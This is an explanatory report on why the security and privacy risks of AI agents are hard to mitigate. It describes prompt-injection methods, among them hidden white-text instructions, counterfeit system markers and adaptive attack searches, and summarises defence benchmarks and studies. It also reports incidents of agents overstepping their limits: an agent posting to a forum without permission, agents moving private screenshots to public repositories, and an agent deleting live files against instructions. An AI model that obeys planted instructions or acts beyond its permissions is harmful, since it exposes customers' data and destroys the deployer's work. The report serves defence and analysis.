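# Barriers to addressing the security and privacy risks of AI agents

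## AI agents, their security and privacy risks, and what it takes to act on them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and tools such as email, files, web browsers or payment services to pursue a goal. A person sets the task in ordinary language, such as "reconcile last month's invoices". The agent splits the task into steps, uses the software each step requires, reads the results and changes its plan when something fails. Companies use agents to process insurance claims, answer customers, write and test code, and order supplies.

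The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issues guidance on computer security, defined AI agent systems in its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Under this definition, an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", software that connects the model to tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes a chatbot that just answers questions. NIST uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, but *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper published in Singapore in 2025, reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents that work together.

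*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission from a Washington think tank, explains why agents are harder to secure than ordinary software. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so testers can check those rules and engineers can trace a fault to particular lines and repair it. An agent's behaviour arises from billions of learned parameters. The same input can lead to different actions, no line of code contains the fault, and even after retraining it is difficult to confirm that the weakness is gone. Chatbots share these defects, but a person has to read a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, whereas an agent acts before anyone reviews its output. An agent also takes in unchecked web pages, files and messages, and it may store notes that carry a bad instruction from one session into the next.

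How dangerous an agent is depends on who uses it and what it can access, as well as on its model. Hayum and colleagues contrast a coding agent that trusted employees use on an internal network with a customer-facing agent that has open web access and an email account. Both could run on the same model, but the second would offer an attacker far more ways in.

### Three kinds of harm

Hijacking happens when an outsider gains control over what an agent does. An attacker may poison the model's training data, plant a backdoor in the model, or use prompt injection, in which the agent treats text it reads, such as an email or web page, as an instruction. Criminals already attempt prompt injection by email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants,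 including an invoice email about a vendor's payment details. Finding these messages does not show that the attacks succeeded.

AI agents can disclose information to the wrong party even when no attacker is involved. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a case that the security company Glow uncovered in 2026. Developers commonly attach before-and-after pictures to a proposed code change to help colleagues review it. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, people can attach pictures through the website, but the command-line interface that agents use lacks this function for private projects. As a workaround, the agents put the pictures in public projects and linked to them. In 93% of cases, the pictures were under a developer's own username rather than the company's account. Some agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill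 and applied it to every task.

At Meta, an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, acting on that answer exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but denied that user data was mishandled.

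An agent can also destroy or corrupt data without an attacker or a leak. In September 2026, a developer told a coding agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, here the live files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that would have allowed recovery. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relies on a single developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so the figures deserve some caution. NIST has a separate category for this type of harm, in which a model that nobody has tampered with can still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

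These harms call for different mitigations, meaning measures that make a security or privacy harm less likely or less severe. A filter for malicious email would not have helped with the screenshots, since no malicious email was involved. A remote backup would have saved the deleted files, but backups cannot undo a leak. The categories also overlap, because outsiders who hijack an agent often do so to obtain data.

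### A purchasing agent that leaks customer records

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent for purchasing. The agent reads suppliers' emails, compares quotations and places orders. Since suppliers ship straight to the wholesaler's customers, the agent can also look up names and addresses in the customer records. The wholesaler at first allowed the agent only to read, then allowed it to send email as well after some months without trouble. The survey behind *Securing Agentic AI* found that this gradual widening of permissions is common.

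A criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and uses it to email a price list. Under the list, in white text on a white background, the criminal has added an instruction to export the customer records and send them to an outside address for a "delivery audit". The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and sends the file. The employee who oversees purchasing sees only a notice that the agent has processed a quotation.

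The case is invented but plausible. *Securing Agentic AI* describes a similar one, in which a staff chatbot reads a doctored page on the company's internal wiki and emails the payroll file to an outsider. This triggers no firewall because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials. Hayum and colleagues mention a malicious web page that gets an online purchasing agent to accept grossly inflated prices. These two cases are also hypothetical. The strongest evidence for the scenario is the invoice email that Barracuda found in real traffic.

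Six parties could have prevented the leak or made it smaller.

| Party | Part in the example | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the underlying AI model | Make the model better at ignoring instructions inside other people's messages |
| Agent vendor | Built the purchasing agent on that model and sold it | Block outgoing messages that contain customer records unless a person approves |
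| Tool provider | Runs the email service that the agent calls | Hold back unusual bulk attachments |
| Deployer | The wholesaler, which put the agent to work on its own data | Let the agent see only the address that the current order needs |
| Employee | Oversees purchasing from day to day | Notice the odd behaviour and stop the agent |
| Regulator | Enforces data protection and security law | Demand safeguards beforehand and penalise their absence |

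The table omits the wholesaler's customers, whose records were stolen. They may later receive fraudulent invoices or convincing scam calls. Most do not know the agent exists, and they have no setting to change and no contract with the company that built it. *Securing Agentic AI* assigns security tasks to twelve groups, from model developers to policymakers, but it also omits people who neither run nor use an agent and whose data it holds. The paper concludes that no single party can guarantee the security of the whole system because different companies control the model, the infrastructure and the data.

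Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found the same split between exposure and responsibility in expert opinion about AI in general. They asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and may revise their ratings. On a five-point scale, the experts gave users and affected members of the public median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. For responsibility, affected people scored 2 to 3 on most risks, while developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies.

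When applied to AI agents, these ratings are a rough guide at best. The study covers risks as varied as disinformation and unemployment, and its measure of responsibility combines who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A high score therefore identifies a party that experts expect to act, but does not establish whether that party can.

### Knowledge, means, authority and motive

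To reduce a risk, a party needs four things: knowledge of the risk and of what would help, the means to carry out the remedy, the authority to do so, and a motive strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks. A barrier is anything that keeps a party from having one or more of these.

One precedent for this list comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set out four things a person supervising an AI system needs in order to mitigate its risks. The supervisor needs causal power, or the ability to change the outcome, which a broken stop button does not provide. The supervisor also needs epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation; self-control, which fails when the work is so dull that attention drifts; and fitting intentions, meaning the wish to avert the harm.

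Knowledge, means and motive correspond closely to epistemic access, causal power and fitting intentions. Authority comes from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the list to AI agents. It keeps causal power and epistemic access, and adds the authority to act and procedures for escalating and fixing problems. That change suits organisations, which seldom fail through inattention and quite often fail because nobody has the right to switch something off. Psychology has a comparable scheme in the COM-B model, which *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes. In this model, a person, group or organisation acts only with the capability, the opportunity and sufficient motivation. These conceptual frameworks help to sort barriers, but they don't measure how much each barrier matters for AI agents.

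In the purchasing example, the missing condition differs by party. The model developer has reason to prevent hijacking, because hijacking damages its reputation, but lacks the means. No known technique guarantees that a model will resist prompt injection, as *Securing Agentic AI* acknowledges.

The agent vendor has the means to stop customer records from leaving by email, since it could build a fixed rule into its software, but its motive to do so is weak. The rule would also hold up legitimate messages to suppliers who need delivery addresses, buyers may prefer a product that interrupts them less, and the people whose records leak are not the vendor's customers.

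The tool provider cannot tell from a request to its email service that the wording came from a stranger's message. The request is well formed and comes from an account authorized to send mail.

The wholesaler rents the agent as an online service and cannot inspect the model or the processing behind it. *Securing Agentic AI* identifies the volume of published recommendations as another difficulty, because buyers struggle to tell which ones apply to them. The wholesaler does control its own customer database, so it probably has more room to act than any other party once it understands the risk.

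A purchasing clerk might notice that the agent opens customer records far more often than orders require. But in many companies the IT department sets access rights, and the clerk has no authority to narrow them. Often the clerk would not notice at all. Jenkins and colleagues point out that someone supervising an agent may see only its final output when the decisive event took place several steps earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask.

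A regulator has authority only over particular parties. Jenkins and colleagues observe that European law assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer and importer, and that these roles do not match the chain of companies behind a working agent. The regulator may be able to fine the wholesaler but have no authority over the firm whose design choice made the leak easy.

A remedy therefore has to address whichever condition is missing. Better guidance would help the wholesaler but would not change the vendor's incentives. A fine would give the vendor a stronger motive to act, but the model developer would still lack a technique that nobody has invented yet. Parties can also make up for one another's gaps. For example, if the vendor disclosed how its product handles outside email, the wholesaler could use its authority over the database to limit the damage.

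### Barriers to mitigation and barriers to adoption

Writing on agent security uses "barrier" to mean either security concerns that keep organisations from using agents or obstacles that keep organisations from making agents secure. In separate parts of its request for information, NIST asks how far security threats create barriers to wider adoption of agents and what impedes developers and deployers from adopting security guidelines and practices. The two questions are easy to confuse because both refer to adoption.

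If the wholesaler's directors decide not to buy a purchasing agent because they fear a leak, that fear is a barrier to adoption. Customers are safe from this particular harm, because not deploying an agent is an effective way to avoid its risks, though the company also gives up its benefits. If the directors buy the agent and then discover that they can only give it access to all customer records or to none, they face a barrier to mitigation, and customers are exposed to a leak.

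Hayum and colleagues argue that security now limits the economic value of agents more than capability does. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that NIST's respondents widely agreed that security concerns hold adoption back. Neither finding explains why a company that already runs an agent leaves it with more access than it needs, so evidence about barriers to adoption cannot stand in for evidence about barriers to addressing the risks.

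The two problems affect each other. Hayum and colleagues expect that, without mature security frameworks, either excessive caution will stall adoption or adoption will outpace security until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Easing the worries without removing the barriers to mitigation would make the second outcome more likely.

### The Valencia workshop

The study by Jenkins and colleagues, published in July 2026, deals most directly with barriers to mitigation. It reports a horizon-scanning exercise, a structured discussion meant to identify emerging problems early, held at the Universitat Politècnica de València from 11 to 13 March 2026. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government took part. They came from Canada, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

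The organisers divided the participants into three fixed groups. Each day participants wrote down ideas alone, discussed and clustered them in subgroups of four or five, and then merged the results. On the first day they considered likely uses of agents and the security and privacy problems that might follow. On the second day they discussed what makes those problems hard to address, and on the third they discussed research, as well as actions for developers and policymakers. After each session the facilitators summarised the output of the three groups and used the summary to frame the next day's work.

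Jenkins and colleagues arrange the results under four themes. The first is legal compliance, governance and liability. A single workflow may combine a model, tools and data that different parties maintain, which makes it hard to establish who controlled a decision. The second theme, on consent, data and context, concerns what a user can meaningfully authorise. For example, an agent trying to book a restaurant may give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to another, leaving the first provider with the address. The third, on human oversight, personalisation and vulnerability, covers when an agent should defer to a person and how growing trust leads people to reveal more than they intended. The last, on transparency, resilience and failure recovery, covers how to detect and contain failures, including those that spread from one agent to others.

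From these themes, the article concludes that the field's basic concepts, including consent, certification and traceability, arose for "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems". Consent depends on people being able to foresee what they are agreeing to. Certification depends on a product behaving in use as it did in the test. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, on whose authority and with which data, and it requires records that tie each action to someone. The purchasing agent shows how these conditions can fail. The customers never foresaw that a machine would forward their records, a test with ordinary supplier emails would not have revealed the problem, and the email log would show a normal message from an authorised account.

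The authors conclude that such concepts need "reconceptualisation rather than refinement", which is a stronger claim than parts of their own article support. They describe the task for legal accountability as making existing duties work across a chain of suppliers. They also record disagreement over whether to discard or adapt the theory of contextual integrity. This theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. The respondents whom Riggs and colleagues summarise also leaned towards adaptation, and widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant to agents.

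The workshop is evidence of which difficulties a group of informed people thought worth raising, but not of which matter most. The article contains no ranking, vote or measure of agreement, whereas Saeri and colleagues counted consensus only where 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median. It also does not explain how the organisers chose the participants. One of its 25 authors lists a company among their affiliations, another lists a data protection authority, and the rest work at universities or research institutes, so the people who build and sell agents may have had little say. An opening presentation used OpenClaw, a popular autonomous assistant, as its example, which may have steered the discussion towards personal assistants and away from systems like the wholesaler's. The authors also used a language model to help summarise the moderators' notes and cluster the themes.

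The article's structure also makes it less useful for studying barriers. It combines material from the three days under the four themes and mixes it with published research, so readers cannot tell which obstacles the experts named on the second day or how many of the three groups named them.

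## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

Model developers cannot yet rule out prompt injection because of the way a language model takes in text. Researchers have measured this barrier in more detail than most others.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts what comes next. The purchasing agent's software builds that sequence by starting with the vendor's standing instructions, then adding the employee's request and a list of available tools. When the agent opens an email, the software appends the email's text and the model predicts again. If the prediction is a request to use a tool, the software carries it out with the agent's permissions.

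An attacker only has to get words into the text an agent reads. If a supplier's email contains a sentence that looks like part of the job, the model may make the same tool call it would make for the employee using it. The attacker needs no password, because the agent is already logged in. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct injection, in which someone types the manipulative text into the chat.

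Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract data without any action by the user. Attackers also do not have to pick a specific victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it.

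### The comparison with SQL injection

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem. Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Some sites built each query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database run it, and so copy or alter the data.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database fills the blanks with the input and treats it only as values, so any SQL typed into a name field is stored or compared as a name and never run as a command, however it is worded.

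David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 after noticing that many web security specialists assumed the two attacks were alike. David C argues that a language model cannot separate instructions from data the way a database separates commands from values, because the model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, or label some of the text as data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

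In the article, David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and suggests not using one where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection is discouraging because better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though a fix exists. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application, with no comparable fix for instructions hidden in data.

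### Can better models close the gap?

Some argue that nobody can fully patch prompt injection because models take instructions and data in one stream, they rely on training alone to distinguish the two, and attackers can adapt and try again.

Current models read instructions and data as a single stream of text. Developers insert markers to show where the system's instructions end and a user's message begins, but models learn from examples to respect these markers, and attackers can counterfeit them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public hacking competition, found that fake system instructions were among the most common successful methods. Variants of them worked against every model in the contest.

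A model can receive instructions and data in a single stream without obeying every stranger's email. People also receive orders and information in the same language, and mostly tell them apart. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper fix. Current models lack the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives, which is that data won't be treated as instructions. Experiments are needed to measure how often models fail in practice.

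*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learned separation holds up against a determined attacker. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve existing defences. Ten address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden output. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

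The team instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write better candidates. In one version, a language model kept altering the most successful texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

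| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off part of the text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Above 95% for both defences, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2%; 100% against StruQ |
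| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen text for attacks | Above 90% against three filters, 71% against a fourth |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about | 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages and presented the harmful action as a routine step in the task. A filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

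These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. They had ample computing power, faced no consequences for failing, and in the filter tests could see how confident the filter was. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because security engineers judge a defence by the strongest opponent it may face. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. The experiment does show that a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence that new ones will fail. However, all twelve defences let a model that has read hostile text choose which actions to take, so the results do not rule out protections that remove that choice.

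### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A defense that rarely fails still gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

By the same formula, an attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 693. Having to make roughly ten times as many attempts may deter someone who writes each message by hand, but not someone who uses a program to write them.

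Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, while independence would predict about 38% and 99%. The formula works fairly well for a few attempts but overstates the danger of many, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others and repetition helps little there. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

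An attacker who sends one message to many agents may not care which of them it works on. At a success rate of 1% per agent, 1,000 agents produce ten successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the agents run on the same model, though, one message may work against a great many of them and another against none.

An attacker usually has to refine a message before it works, and the failed attempts leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls as a possible early warning. A wholesaler might notice 100 strange price lists from one supplier, but if an attacker sent one message to each of 100 wholesalers, no single company would see the pattern.

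### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents that ran on 22 leading models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, held the competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes totalling $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a policy for the agent to follow and a forbidden result for the attacker to achieve, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

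Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The competition's main measure instead divides successes by user sessions, which gives a rate of 12.7%. On this measure, the rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Every model broke its policy at least once for every type of forbidden behaviour.

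The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt broke the policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, so an attacker can develop a message on one model and use it against another.

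The tools were simulated and the prizes attracted skilled people, so these rates do not predict how often companies suffer such attacks. More important for mitigation, the study found that larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, and that extra reasoning time made little difference for some of them. Developers therefore cannot count on general progress to solve the problem and have to work specifically on resistance to hijacking.

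### How far the rates have fallen

Some developers have since done that work and reported the results in system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In September, Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in a similar setting. Browser agents also improved. VentureBeat gives per-attempt rates without safeguards of 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 2.64%. The tests changed between cards, so the exact ratios mean little, but the fall is too large to be explained by small changes in method.

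Attack success rates also differ widely between developers. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks drawn from its public competitions. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, and the models did not all run with the same safeguards. Even so, the spread suggests that several developers could lower their rates considerably with existing methods.

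A model's measured rate of successful prompt injections depends heavily on the test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in July. By September it was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the testers had begun to include the older models that sometimes answer in Opus 5's place. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the July benchmark, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests. These two results don't contradict each other, because the first covers up to 15 attempts and the second is an average rate on different attacks. But a buyer who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of the model depending on which it was.

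OpenAI's tests show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the 2025 competition did. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, a model covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), had robustness scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The model failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and almost three times in 100 indirect ones.

A stronger attacker can undo much of the apparent progress. Anthropic tested its models on 40 coding scenarios with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts at each. The existing version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model.

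Against Fable 5.1, the new version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect the material a tool returns before the model acts on it. The success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

Two details make these results less alarming. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and a real attacker seldom knows a company's set-up so well. Also, every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 was on a request answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. A filter against cyberattacks had diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and none of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But users of the product get whichever model answers, so the filter had made them more exposed to hijacking by sending many requests to the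 more vulnerable model.

The best results come from combining several layers of defense. In the browser test, Anthropic turned on "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, and none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The attacks also came from earlier work against an older model, so the result does not show how well auto mode would work against an attacker who adapts to it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

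### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

All these rates measure how often a model follows hidden instructions. A system can stay secure even then, provided the model's mistake cannot affect anything valuable. This is the best argument against the view that agents will always be insecure. The NCSC article favours deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, with the same result every time. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance takes a similar approach.

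Under one simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the purchasing agent reads a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier may do, such as record a quotation, and could not open the customer records. A hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the software would block the request.

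*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a more elaborate design of this kind that divides the work between two models and ordinary software. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to find the cheapest of three quotations and order from that supplier.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language that fetches the three emails, extracts a price from each, compares them and places an order.
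2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to understand an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything it computes from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a customer's address to go to the supplier who ships the order and to nobody else.

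The poisoned price list would have little effect here. The planning model never reads it. The second model does, but it cannot send email or open records. The program contains no step that exports customer data, and the attacker cannot add one by finding better wording, just as input to a parameterised query cannot change the query's structure.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where labelled data may go, but not whether the values are true. A malicious email could still make the second model report a false price, and the wholesaler might then order from the wrong supplier. Someone also has to write correct policies for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this checking with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do on a computer. If a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL also checks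 where the message's contents came from.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. Some requests fit the design badly because the right next step depends on the contents of an email. For example, if an employee tells the agent to do whatever a supplier asks, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the supplier's message.

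*Operationalizing CaMeL* finds another weakness in the interpreter. Even restricted Python lets values change type and lets errors redirect a program, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions, so that software could check each program before it runs.

### Who can act

Model developers can make attacks succeed less often, and many seem to have room to do so, given how much success rates differ between companies. They can also publish rates for adaptive attackers and for repeated attempts. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, which covered attacks the company already knew about. An agent vendor can learn little from such a score about how much protection to add, and testing also has wider limits that no single figure can overcome.

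Agent vendors decide what a successful attack can reach by choosing whether the model that reads outside mail can also use tools, and which actions ordinary software will block. A company such as Anthropic is both a model developer and an agent vendor, and it can add probes and filters to its own products. Another vendor that builds on the same model cannot assume that the results for those products apply to its own.

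The vendor could have prevented the leak, no matter how easily the model was fooled, by blocking the purchasing agent's access to customer records in any step that handles a supplier's email. This required no advance in AI research, so the obstacle is the vendor's weak incentive to do it.

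## The trade-off between an agent's safety and its usefulness

A vendor that declines to block the purchasing agent's access to customer records may argue that doing so would make the product worse. Companies buy agents because they can read, decide and act without constant help, and a restriction removes some of that ability. The argument holds only if no better design would avoid the loss.

### True and false trade-offs

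A trade-off between an agent's safety and its usefulness is real only if no available design would improve both, so that any further gain in one reduces the other.

Barring the purchasing agent from all outside email would stop the leak, but it would also keep the agent from corresponding with suppliers. Ordinary software can instead check each recipient against a list of approved suppliers, which keeps most of the safety of a ban and most of the usefulness of email. A vendor that compares only a full ban with unrestricted email sees a harder choice than it has to make.

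| Design | Effect on the hidden instruction | Effect on purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Email to anyone, all customer records open | The agent sends the whole file to the criminal | None |
| No outside email | No records leave by email | Employees write to suppliers themselves |
| Email to approved suppliers only | The software blocks the criminal's outside address | New suppliers wait until an employee adds them |
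| Approved suppliers, plus a tool that returns one delivery address per order | The agent has no customer file to send | Employees also handle questions that span many orders |

The list alone offers less protection than it seems to, because the criminal in this example controls a real supplier's mailbox and could ask the agent to send the file there. The address tool removes most of that risk because it takes an order number and returns a single address. It also makes it harder for the agent to pick the wrong customer. For routine orders, the tool is therefore safer and probably more accurate than open access to the records, so there was no real trade-off between safety and usefulness.

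Finding new suppliers still involves a real trade-off. An agent that may write to unapproved companies can find cheaper suppliers, but if it is hijacked, it can also write to a criminal. Requiring an employee to approve each new company reduces this risk but slows the search.

The available designs also depend on who is choosing. If the product has only a single switch for outside email, the wholesaler has to trade safety against usefulness, but the vendor could remove that trade-off by adding a list of approved recipients. A better design also takes money to build and maintain, even when it doesn't make the agent less useful. Explaining why firms leave agents exposed therefore requires evidence that separates lost usefulness from the cost of engineering.

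### What developers at IBM reported

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 agent developers from different product teams at IBM. The developers' agents did work such as customer support, IT operations and corporate services.

The researchers adapted the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which earlier work had used to explain why people do or do not adopt security practices. Its three parts are awareness of a harm, motivation to act on it and ability to do so, which correspond to knowledge, motive and means. The framework has no separate category for authority, so the researchers put unclear ownership of risks, which 15 of the 35 described, under motivation.

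Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that worried them most for their product, and rated the relevance of related risks. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, developers recalled recent team discussions of such risks. Each developer then ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had rated relevant, and explained the order. Finally, they drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce.

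A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the purchasing agent, the risk might be that customer records leak. A hidden instruction in an email is one cause, and a recipient list is a preventive control because it keeps the instruction from causing a leak. Fraudulent invoices are one consequence, and an early warning to customers is a protective control because it limits the damage. For each preventive control, the interviewer asked what had made it difficult and what the team had given up.

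Developers described these obstacles, and many of them raised more than one:

| Obstacle | Developers, of 35 | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 | Controls complicate prompts, tool permissions and memory, and need upkeep as attacks change |
| Unpredictable controls | 17 | Many controls run on AI models themselves and can fail as the agent does |
| No mature controls | 13 | Agents are too new for established methods, and existing ones fit only some products |
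| Lost performance | 12 | Limits on tools or data make the agent less flexible, accurate or valuable |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Teams built other features first |
| Time pressure | 9 | Products and models changed faster than teams could test and add safeguards |
| Running cost | 6 | Extra checks use extra computation |

The unpredictable controls include validator agents, which review another agent's work. One developer objected that a validator adds "another point of failure". Another team's validator had not been trained on the product's subject and could not always determine whether an agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended.

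Lee and colleagues' main finding is that developers reduce risk by making their products less agentic. Fifteen developers limited their agent's ability to adapt, for instance by replacing open-ended planning with a fixed sequence of steps. Eight restricted its tools and environment, seven had a person confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One developer complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is.

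However, making a product less agentic does not always make it less useful. The developer who made that complaint had also given the agent tools with narrow purposes, which left less room for confusion. Another added checkpoints to long tasks so that users could correct the agent without waiting an hour. A third stopped an agent from combining a confidential sales database with Google Search but let it use each separately. These measures resemble the approved-recipient list more than the ban on email. The interviews establish that developers restrict their agents, but not that every restriction made the product worse.

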